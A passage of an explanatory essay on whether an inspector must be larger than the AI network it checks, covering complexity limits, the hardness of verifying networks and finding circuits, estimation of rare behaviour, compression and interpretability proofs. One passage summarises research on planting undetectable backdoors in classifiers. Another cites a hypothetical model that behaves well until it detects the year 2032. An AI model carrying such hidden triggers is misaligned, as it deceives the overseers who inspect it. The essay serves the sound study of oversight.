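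With N bits of axioms, nobody can prove that a particular string has complexity greater than N + c, where c is a constant. Baez reports that c is at most 2,359 bits for one version of the programming language LISP. At his request, an experienced programmer estimated that N + c is a few kilobytes for ordinary arithmetic. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare a similar figure with the terabytes of information in the largest AI models.

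The inspector can therefore prove that 10 billion bits are enough, by producing the account, but it cannot prove from ordinary mathematics that the target needs more than a few kilobytes. No exact account can be shorter than K(f), but since nobody can prove that K(f) is large for a particular network, nobody can prove that the network is too complex for a small exact account. There can still be strong evidence that K(f) is large. If someone drew a million phone numbers at random and the target recites them all, K(f) is almost certainly at least about 33 million bits. That confidence depends on knowing how the numbers were drawn, and no proof about the finished file can replace that knowledge.

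In principle a larger inspector could do better here. Chaitin shows that n + c bits of the right axioms are enough to determine the exact complexity of every string with complexity below n, and to identify all the strings with complexity n or more. The axioms need only state how many programs shorter than n bits eventually stop. But no general method can compute that number, and the length of the proofs grows faster than any computable function of n. Another 128 billion bits of memory would not help an inspector that could not find out what to store there. Legg found the same limit for his predictors. Once n is beyond roughly 1,000, a given set of axioms cannot prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n.

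### The size of a description and the size of its reader

All these theorems concern either exact accounts of one target or predictors that must work for every target. They don't apply to an account that is right about one trained network 99 per cent of the time, unless the network's answers are as patternless as coin flips.

They also concern K, and the number of weights can be a poor guide to K. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules and a training algorithm, without any human games. Its network is large, but someone with the rules, the algorithm and the starting value of the random-number generator could train it again and get the same weights, provided the hardware repeated every calculation exactly. The complexity of the weights is therefore at most the length of that recipe, however many weights there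 are. A language model has no such short recipe, because the recipe would have to include the training text. At about 17 bits per token, 15 trillion tokens come to 250 trillion bits, roughly 2,000 times the size of the target's file.

AlphaZero's training recipe is a short, exact and complete description of the network, but it does not explain any of the network's moves. Chaitin, in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, writes that "comprehension is compression" and argues that a theory as long as its data explains nothing. That seems right, but the recipe shows that a short description can also fail to explain. Someone who wanted to know why the network chose a certain move would have to repeat the training and then start inspecting the weights. Finzi and colleagues object that Kolmogorov complexity (K) ignores computing time. Measured by K, AlphaZero learned almost nothing, which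 they consider plainly wrong.

A short description can also be impossible to find. Cryptographers use generators that turn a short secret key into billions of bits, and they believe that no feasible test can distinguish a good generator's output from coin flips. The key and the generator together describe the output completely, but nobody without the key can discover that description from the output. If part of a network worked like this, its K would be small, but that would not help the inspector.

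A small program can read a long description. Chaitin's definition of complexity relies on a universal computer, a fixed machine that can run a program of any length supplied as data. Similarly, the code that runs a neural network can stay the same whether the file holds 8 million weights or 8 billion. Even if the target had no description shorter than its 128 billion bits, a program of a few kilobytes could read them from a disk and reproduce every output. The target's conditional complexity, which counts only what a program must add when the file is already available, is almost zero.

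Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person who read English prose day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading the target's file would take 32 years. No one could remember it, since the record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

A machine with no disk must hold both an exact description of the target and the code that runs it. If the target's 128 billion bits cannot be compressed, the old intuition is correct and the inspector must be larger than the target, but only by a few kilobytes, which is less than one part in a million.

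## Does predicting a network take more computing than running it?

A program only a few kilobytes larger than the target can hold an exact copy of it, so storage hardly limits an inspector. Compute might limit it, and the amount needed depends mostly on whether the inspector must predict what the target does on one input or on every input.

### One input

To predict the target's output on one prompt, an inspector can run its copy of the target, which takes about 16 billion operations per token, the same as running the target itself. If the inspector runs on a different kind of machine, it has to translate the target's steps into its own, which takes somewhat more operations. Hennie and Stearns proved in 1966 that one general-purpose machine can imitate T steps of any machine of a standard theoretical type in about T log T steps. For 16 billion steps, the logarithm is about 34. Real computers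 usually need fewer extra steps because they can access any location in memory directly.

The overhead is far larger if a language model does the arithmetic in writing. Suppose an inspector of the target's size wrote one token for each of the 16 billion operations. Writing each token would itself take 16 billion operations, so predicting a single token of the target's output would take about 2.6 × 10²⁰. An inspector avoids this overhead if it can run a program on an ordinary computer to do the arithmetic.

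An inspector can sometimes predict a network's output with much less work than a forward pass. If the network's last layer is all zeros, for example, the output is always zero. But no method can offer such a shortcut for every program. Suppose a predictor could always work out within one hour what any program would print within ten. Someone could then write a program, C, that reads the text of any program, uses the predictor to find what that program would print when given its own text, and prints something else. When C is given its own text, it finishes in little more than an hour, so the predictor should predict its output correctly. But C prints something other than what the predictor predicted, so no such predictor can exist.

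This is the idea behind the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. Given sufficiently more time, computers can solve problems that no program can solve in less time. Legg's sequences, which reverse each of a predictor's guesses, use the same trick. The theorem rules out a shortcut that works for all programs, but any particular program may still have one. An inspector with a table of the target's answers to all 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts could predict any of those answers with a single look-up, though somebody would first have to run the target on every prompt.

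The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many particular systems have no shortcut either, which he calls computational irreducibility. His favourite examples are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, anyone can find the colour of a given cell in the millionth row by comparing two 20-digit binary numbers, without working out the rows in between. Under Rule 30, which is hardly more complicated, the pattern looks random, and Wolfram knew no way to find the colour of a distant cell except by computing the rows before it. This doesn't prove that no shortcut exists, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether the nth cell of the centre column takes at least about n steps to compute.

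Even if a network's forward pass is irreducible, an inspector needs only as much compute as the target to predict one answer.

### Every input

A small network with n inputs, each either 0 or 1, has 2ⁿ possible input combinations. Someone who wants to know whether any of them makes the network output "yes" could try them all. With 10 inputs there are 1,024 combinations, and a laptop can try them in an instant. With 60 inputs there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that ran the network a billion times a second would need 37 years. With 70 inputs it would need about 37,000 years.

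An inspector that has the weights may not have to try every combination of inputs. If the network adds up its 60 inputs and outputs "yes" when the total exceeds 40, the inspector can read this rule from the weights. Finding a method that works for every network is harder.

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If an inspector knew which ReLUs received positive numbers, the rest of the network would be multiplication and addition, and the inspector could use linear programming, a standard technique, to check quickly whether any input produces a given output. But each ReLU can receive either a positive or a negative number, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases.

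Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the difficulty lies in the problem and not just in this method. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input, within given limits, that leads to an output within given limits. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here a solution is an input, and one forward pass checks it. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a quick method for solving any one of them would provide a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

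The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, the player has to make a list of clauses true, each of the form "A or B or C", where any of the three may also be negated. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then test a clause, because

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 0 if a, b and c are all 0, and equals 1 otherwise. For a negated variable, the network uses 1 − a in place of a. A network can test every clause in this way and add up the results. Asking whether its output can ever equal the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. An inspector that could quickly answer every such question about ReLU networks could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and with it every other problem in NP.

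Katz and colleagues also built a program, Reluplex, to answer these questions. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, explains that Reluplex puts off deciding whether a ReLU is on or off for as long as possible, though the number of cases can still grow exponentially. Katz and colleagues tested it on 45 networks from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network has only five inputs and 300 ReLUs, but those ReLUs allow up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

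One property Reluplex checked was that the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" stays below a certain threshold when another aircraft is distant and much slower. It proved this for 41 of the networks, splitting about 1.5 million cases in total over four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. Most of these networks were therefore far easier to check than the worst case, but they are tiny compared with a language model of 8 billion weights, which typically has several hundred thousand such units.

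The computing time also depended on how many inputs a question covered. In another test, Katz and colleagues asked whether small changes to a given input could alter one network's advice, a question that covers more than one input but not all of them. For one of the inputs, Reluplex took 6 seconds to show that changes of up to 0.01 in each number could not alter the advice, and about four hours to show the same for changes of up to 0.1.

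### Finding the part of a network that does a job

Researchers often want to find a circuit, a subset of a network's neurons and the connections between them that accounts for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this is for simple layered ReLU networks. Suppose an inspector wants a circuit of at most k neurons that, by itself, gives the same output as the whole network on one input. The inspector can easily check a proposed circuit by running both it and the network and comparing their outputs. But a network of 1,000 neurons has about 10³⁰¹ subsets of neurons, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a small enough circuit exists is NP-complete. Even a question about a single input can therefore be hard if the answer has to be a short account of the mechanism rather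 than a prediction.

If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking a proposed circuit may mean searching all the inputs. This version of the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. The difference between matching on some inputs and matching on all of them helps explain interpretability illusions, in which a circuit matches the network on the inputs researchers tested but fails on others.

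An inspector can easily find a circuit that reproduces the network's output on one input if the circuit can be any size and the inspector only has to name at least one neuron the circuit cannot do without. It can list the neurons in any order and remove them from the front. The output is right with none removed and wrong with all removed (unless the network gives the same answer with no neurons at all), so at some point removing one more neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one. The inspector can find such a point by repeatedly halving the stretch of the list that must contain it, which takes about ten runs for 1,000 neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing.

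The table below gives Adolfi and colleagues' results for several such questions. "Easy" means that a quick method exists, and "hard" means that none exists if P ≠ NP.

| Question about a network | On given inputs | On every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most k neurons reproduce the output by themselves? | Hard | Probably harder still |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | Hard | Hard |
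| Can at most k neurons carry over the output from another input, if they take their activations from it? | Hard | Hard |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and fails without one known neuron? | Easy | Unknown |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Easy | Unknown |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group? | Hard, unless the group is small | Hard, unless the group and the number of network inputs are small |

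Settling for a circuit that is only close to the smallest does not make the search much easier. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, proved that, if P ≠ NP, no quick method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Their results apply to any inspector, human or machine, even one that can see and change every weight.

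Practical tools do not guarantee that the circuit they find is the smallest. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, CircuitLasso, which needs computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. Doubling that number roughly quadruples the computation, which is still manageable.

All these hardness results concern the worst case. A method counts as slow if it is slow on some networks, even if those networks encode 3-SAT puzzles and nobody would ever train them. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing tools often give conflicting results and miss important neurons. The results for the aircraft networks are more encouraging. Reluplex needed about 37,000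 splits for each network it verified on the property about distant aircraft, a negligible fraction of the worst-case number.

### What ten times the compute buys

When the worst case applies, an inspector ten times larger than the target can check only slightly larger networks than an inspector the same size as the target. If every extra input doubles the work, ten times the compute is enough for about three more inputs, so an inspector that could check a network with 60 inputs in 37 years could check one with 63 in the same time. In the password search, each extra token in the prompt multiplies the number of prompts by 100,000, so ten times the compute is not enough for even one more token.

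An inspector's size matters more for the easy questions. If the work grows with the square of the number of neurons, ten times the compute is enough for a network about three times as large. A larger inspector therefore has a real advantage on questions that an inspector the same size as the network could also answer given more time, but almost no advantage on questions that the same-sized inspector couldn't answer.

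### Networks that run in a loop

Two theorems might seem to imply that no inspector could ever determine whether the target will reveal its password. Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs stop. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every question about what a program computes, except trivial ones whose answer is the same for all programs.

But neither theorem applies to a single forward pass, which always stops because the network has a fixed number of layers. The network also has a finite vocabulary and accepts prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle, an inspector could run the network on all of them and answer any question about its outputs. This may take impossibly long, but an inspector with unlimited time could finish, whereas Turing's limit would hold even then.

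The theorems do apply when the network runs in a loop and can write to unlimited memory, because such a system can run any program. Suppose someone tells it to run a certain program and reveal the password when the program finishes. Predicting whether the system will ever reveal the password then requires predicting whether the program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program of any size can do that in every case, so a larger inspector has the same problem.

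Real memories are finite, which removes the obstacle in principle. If the target's memory holds only its last 65,536 tokens and it always picks the most probable next one, its memory has 10³²⁷⁶⁸⁰ possible states. Eventually a state must recur, and from then on the target repeats itself. The wait could be far too long to be practical, so a finite memory of this size is little better than an infinite one. Questions about a limited number of tokens are much easier to answer. To learn whether the target will reveal the password in its next million tokens from a given starting point, an inspector can run a copy for a million tokens, which takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations plus whatever attention adds. If the target also receives outside messages during the run, the copy needs the same messages or guesses at them.

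### Behaviour that someone has hidden

Hard cases can be created deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, if standard digital signatures are secure, a dishonest developer can plant behaviour in any classifier so that no efficient inspector can detect it from inputs and outputs alone. They also proved that, for certain simple kinds of network, no efficient inspector can detect the planted behaviour even with all the weights, assuming that some mathematical problems about lattices are hard.

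"Efficient" here covers any inspector whose compute grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem, so making the inspector ten or a thousand times larger than the target does not help once the developer has chosen a long enough secret key. The result applies only when someone hides the behaviour on purpose, and it does not show that ordinary training ever produces anything similar.

### Estimating the average from the weights

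Hardness results don't rule out an inspector that only estimates an average, with some error. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has focused on such estimates since 2025. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it set the goal of learning about a network's outputs with less computation than random sampling requires.

Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many runs. Sampling also misses rare events. If a network does something dangerous on one input in a million, 100,000 runs will probably not show it. In *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton, the centre's director, gives the harder example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

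A network's average output can sometimes be calculated from its weights, without running it. Suppose a ReLU receives random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It outputs zero half of the time, and a short calculation shows that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole networks of ReLUs. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the average of each activation and how the activations vary together. After a ReLU the numbers no longer follow a bell curve, so the method also tracks corrections called cumulants, the third of which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computing.

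For a network whose layers are n neurons wide, a forward pass takes on the order of n² operations. Sampling needs about 1/ε² passes to bring the typical error down to ε, so it takes about n²/ε² operations. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes about n/ε² operations, which is n times fewer. The proof covers wide networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth units instead of ReLUs, and it requires ε to be small. They also ran the method on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. It beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four, but with eight layers the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

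The method also worked for rare events. With about as much compute as 5,695 runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. For probabilities that small, sampling with the same compute is worse than guessing zero. The method still could not find a password that only one prompt in 10⁵⁰ brings out. An average so close to zero would be of little use to a regulator who needs to know that no such prompt exists.

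In 2026 the centre and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better estimates, and the contest showed how much a network's depth matters. The networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in that phase tended to be variations on sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's digest of the entries, describes a method based on the weights whose error was 77 per cent lower than that of the comparable method of Wu and colleagues, but still about eight times that of a good sampling scheme with carefully spaced inputs.

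For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and only 16 layers deep, and the order reversed. The contestant 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that calculations from the weights beat pure sampling by a factor of about 200 on the contest's score, which combines error and compute. The rules allowed enough compute for about 65,000 forward passes, and the entry used about a quarter of that, equivalent to running the network some 16,000 times. Inspecting the weights therefore took far more compute than running the network once, but far less than finding the same average by running it many times.

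These networks were untrained. The method of Wu and colleagues depends on their random weights, which keep the activations close to a bell curve. Training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and the method cannot identify which ones to track. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the estimator "advice" that points them out, which a separate procedure would update at each step of training. The advice might be a compressed description of the weights. The centre concedes that this version does not quite work, because a network could begin by computing a one-way function of its weights, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and a short description of the weights would then be the wrong advice.

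Wu and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that a calculation from the weights can match any other method of estimating a network's behaviour, provided the inspector also has a record of how training produced those weights. If so, an inspector could, for instance, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play any games. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of notes on the centre's research, says the goal for trained networks is to learn this record, called the "advice", during training, with the same compute budget as the training.

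## How far can a trained network be compressed?

If a real network still works after its file is compressed, its shortest description is at most as long as the compressed file. Nobody can prove how short that description is.

### Fewer bits and fewer weights

The simplest method, quantisation, rounds the weights. The target's file uses 16 bits for each weight, enough to distinguish 65,536 values. If each weight is limited to 16 values, 4 bits are enough, and the file shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) compares models at several levels of precision. For a given amount of storage, models with 4 bits per weight were the most accurate on altered trivia questions. On this result, 4 gigabytes would be better filled with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each than with 4 billion of 8 bits or 16 billion of 2 bits.

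Results below 4 bits are less consistent. In the same comparison, a 3-bit version of LLaMA-3-70B was about as accurate as the 4-bit version. But 3-bit rounding generally changed the output probabilities noticeably more than 4-bit rounding, so two copies can be similarly accurate and still behave differently. In *pQuant* (2026), at 1.3 billion weights, models trained with one or two bits per weight remained worse than a 16-bit model, but a design that keeps small parts of the network at 8 bits nearly closed the gap. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how models are evaluated. Studies that find severe damage often measure only how well the model predicts text and leave out the best rounding techniques.

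The lowest figures are close to one bit per weight. *Sliced-Wasserstein Distribution Alignment Loss Improves the Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews LowRA, a fine-tuning method that kept strong accuracy down to 1.15 bits. At one bit per weight, the target would fit in one gigabyte.

Pruning deletes weights. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh deleted 60 per cent of the weights of a 175-billion-weight model without retraining it, and it predicted text almost as well as before. Deleting half the weights saves less than half the storage, because the file must also record which weights remain. For the target, the remaining half takes up 8 gigabytes, and a list marking each position as kept or deleted takes up 1 gigabyte more.

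None of this makes the network easier to understand. The 4-bit copy still has 8 billion weights, connected as before, so anyone who could not understand the original will not understand the copy. Lillicrap and Kording point out that people still cannot make sense of networks trained on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, even when researchers have compressed them to about 100,000 adjustable numbers.

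Even 100,000 numbers may be far too many to understand. *AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, describes a network with 432 weights that picks out the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. At 16 bits per weight, it would fill 864 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do (one, for example, keeps track of the largest number so far), but most of the other 11 have too many connections to be analysed the same way. ARC also built a somewhat larger network by hand that does the task with 99 per cent accuracy, but still could not fully explain the trained one. The largest network in the collection that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 weights. ARC's standard is strict, since it wants an explanation from which one can calculate the network's accuracy, but its results show that a very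 small file can still be hard to understand.

### Smaller models with the same skills

Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Developers also keep improving their data and training methods, so new models need fewer weights to match the test scores of old ones. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this trend with capability density. A model's density is the number of weights a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the model's actual number of weights. A model with a density of 2 does as well as a reference model twice its size. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that density doubled about every 3.3 months across the 29 open models in the original analysis. At that rate, a model released a year after the target could match its scores with about 650 million weights. Density depends on the choice of tests,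 and it is only a relative measure because nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability.

Matching the target's scores does not make a small model a compressed copy of it. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models factual questions and compared pairs of models on the obscure questions that both got wrong. Pairs with the same weights gave the same wrong answer to 30 to 55 per cent of these questions, while the median for pairs from different companies was zero. An inspector who analysed the smaller model would therefore learn one way of reaching the target's scores, but the target might reach them differently.

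### How many facts fit into a weight

Some of what a network contains cannot be compressed. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a network can memorise by training hundreds of models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. They used random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If a set of strings takes 100 million bits to write down without the trained network but only 70 million with it, the network has stored 30 million bits. They increased the number of strings until the amount stored stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a weight store no recoverable information.

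Other experiments give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds 2 bits per weight for facts such as the capital of a country, even after the weights are rounded to 8 bits. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds up to about 2 bits per weight in small add-on networks and treats this as a lower bound. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds about 0.8 bits per weight for random labels. The total a network can memorise depends on the material and how long it trains, but in this last study, as in earlier ones, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. These figures give the target a capacity of 6 to 29 billion bits, compared with the 128 billion bits in its file.

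A network that had memorised 3.6 random bits per weight could not keep them all when compressed to 2 bits per weight, because there are fewer possible files of that size than possible sets of memorised bits. If a network seems to lose nothing at 2 bits per weight, either it held no more than that amount of information, or it lost something that nobody tested.

A complete description of a network must include the facts it has memorised, which limits how short the description can be, as with the million phone numbers. Li's example is the year an institution was founded. Knowing roughly what kind of institution it is might narrow the year to 500 possibilities, but any description still needs about 9 bits to specify which one. If the target holds 2 bits of facts per weight, an exact account of its behaviour needs 16 billion bits for the facts alone. At Suzuki and Wang's rate of 4 billion bits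 a year, a person would need four years to read them.

Li tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently, using 1,400 questions that range from common knowledge to the very obscure. If capability density applied to facts, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Models with ten times as many weights scored about 16 points higher on these questions. On GPQA Diamond, whose hard science questions depend more on reasoning, accuracy at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. Li counts a refusal to answer as wrong, so the factual results could miss some improvement if newer models refuse more often, but the difference between facts and reasoning is large.

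Skills may therefore have much shorter descriptions than facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a network's description length typically falls when it stops merely memorising its training examples and begins to handle new ones. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that if a network has more weights than training examples and still does well on new ones, the algorithm inside it must have a shorter description than the weights. This is a good reason to expect hidden structure in many small networks, but a weaker one for the target, which had nearly 1,900 training tokens per weight. The target could have used all its weights and still been unable to memorise its data.

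### Describing a network by its recipe

As with AlphaZero, repeating the training exactly would reproduce the target's weights, so the training recipe is a complete description of them. The recipe includes the training text, which is far longer than the file of weights, so it doesn't help an inspector that lacks the text. But an inspector that already has the text needs only the code and the random-number generator's starting value, which might take up a few kilobytes. The target's conditional complexity given the text is therefore tiny, however many facts the target has memorised.

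Rebuilding the network from its recipe means repeating the training, which takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. With the same amount of computation, an inspector could run the finished target on 45 trillion tokens. Repeating the training would give the inspector only the weights, which it could have copied at the start.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a trained network's weights can be explained briefly, and conclude that people should instead try to understand the network's architecture, objective and learning rule. Researchers can state these in a few equations and change them to build better networks. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. Human DNA contains at most about 6 billion bits, far fewer of which can concern the brain, so the rules for the brain's development may be much simpler than the finished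 organ.

This is sensible advice for someone who wants to build networks or understand them as a class, but it does not help a regulator who wants to know whether a particular network will reveal a password. Reading the recipe might show that the password appears in the training text, but not whether the network memorised it or which prompts would make the network reveal it. Rough knowledge of the data also poorly predicts what a network has absorbed. Li found that a computer scientist's citation count and a related measure together explained only about 35 per cent of the variation in how many models recognised the scientist.

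The recipe also doesn't reveal which algorithm a network has learned. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) discusses networks that learn to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. These networks may learn either of two algorithms, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza", depending on how much their design relies on attention. Researchers found these algorithms by examining the internals of trained networks. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that a trained network's weights are useful for the exact task it already performs, which is the task the regulator is asking about.

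### Shortening a proof instead of a network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure how much an explanation helps. They trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four input numbers, each from 0 to 63. An inspector can establish a network's exact accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The record of those runs is a very long proof of that accuracy. An inspector who understands the network's mechanism should be able to write a shorter one.

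The network attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. Suppose the input is 50, 7, 12, 30. The output is a mixture of contributions from these numbers, so Gross and colleagues could prove that if the network is right on simpler inputs such as 50, 7, 7, 30 and 50, 12, 12, 30, it is right on this one too. They therefore had to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

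| Proof | Operations to check it | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group and parts of the network separately | 2.1 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for combining the parts | 2.1 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The last two rows show that a better explanation of how the network works can also improve the guarantee with about the same number of operations. When a proof treats parts of a network separately, it adds up the worst case for each, even if those cases could never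 occur together. Gross and colleagues knew which quantities hardly vary and used this to exclude some of the impossible combinations, which doubled the guarantee.

Longer inputs make the advantage much larger. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10³⁶ possible inputs, and even one operation per input would take nearly two trillion times as much compute as training the target. The second kind of proof would need only about 25 times as many operations as before, according to the rule Gross and colleagues give for its compute.

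These proofs shorten the record of running the network on every input, as Gross explained to Filan (2025) in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. They do not compress the network itself, which has only 8,320 weights. Even the 34-million-operation proof is far longer than a list of those weights. An explanation of the network could therefore be larger than the network and still shorten the proof. This may be true of sparse autoencoders, which are added networks that rewrite activations in terms of a large dictionary of features. Gross counts only the computation needed to check a proof, and finding one may take far longer.

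The main obstacle is noise. The dominant pattern in the networks' attention is about 620 times stronger than the next, and the remaining noise hardly affects the answers. But a proof has to allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues bounded the errors in each part of the calculation separately, the total was so large that the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small, which would make proofs about deep networks much harder to shorten.

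Later work has gone somewhat further. *Modular addition without black-boxes* finds that one layer estimates the area under a curve, with each neuron adding one thin rectangle. Earlier researchers had described that layer only by listing its output for every input, which compresses nothing. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), useful guarantees now exist for modular addition and some related tasks, but the main barrier to larger models is that people must write each proof by hand.

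Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used an automatic solver to check explanations of specific behaviours in a network the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Somani had to remove one kind of operation and replace some attention components with short programs, so the guarantees apply to the modified network. They also cover only a stated set of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) provides guarantees about mechanisms inside pretrained networks, but each guarantee covers only inputs close to a particular input. Nobody has produced a compact proof about everything a large language model does.

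### Can a terabyte fit into a paragraph?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that a short account of an advanced model is possible. The model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have made the model vastly smaller. They add that a short account leaves out the edge cases, where the danger often lies.

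Hendrycks and Hiscott's first argument is right about exact explanations, which can be no shorter than K(f), and the memorised facts alone take up many kilobytes. But an inspector can understand how a telephone directory works without learning the numbers in it. If a network keeps its facts apart from the procedures that use them, a short account of the procedures could be accurate while the facts stay on a disk. Nobody has shown that a large network separates the two this cleanly. ARC's 432-weight network also suggests that length is only part of the problem, since its whole file is shorter than the paragraph Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind.

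The point about edge cases is harder to answer. A compact proof that guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy still allows for errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the average network makes only about 13,000. A regulator who needs to rule out a single disastrous answer could not rely on that guarantee.

Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying networks from the top down, as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule. They would look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and adjust those patterns directly. Lillicrap and Kording are sceptical of a similar analogy between brains and gases. A few quantities such as temperature and pressure can describe a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each unit of a brain may be different and may carry traces of everything it has learned.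 The units of a network full of facts could be like this too, though a coarse description might still predict some of the network's behaviour well.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to sceptics that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because people built the networks and can examine every part of them. This is a good reason to keep trying, but complete access to the weights does not make them simpler. Potts also concedes that interpretability has not yet had a clear success in making AI safer.

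Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, offers more direct evidence. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention components, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team did this by training new networks with few connections, so the result does not show that existing networks have equally simple circuits.

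A commenter on Gao's post replies that no person could contain all the detail in an AI system. Looking up only the relevant part would not be enough for a perfect answer, because hidden structure elsewhere in the network might make the answer wrong. This seriously limits what a person can know unaided, but a machine with enough compute could search the whole network for such structure.

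## Why are the tools that break networks into features often larger than the networks?

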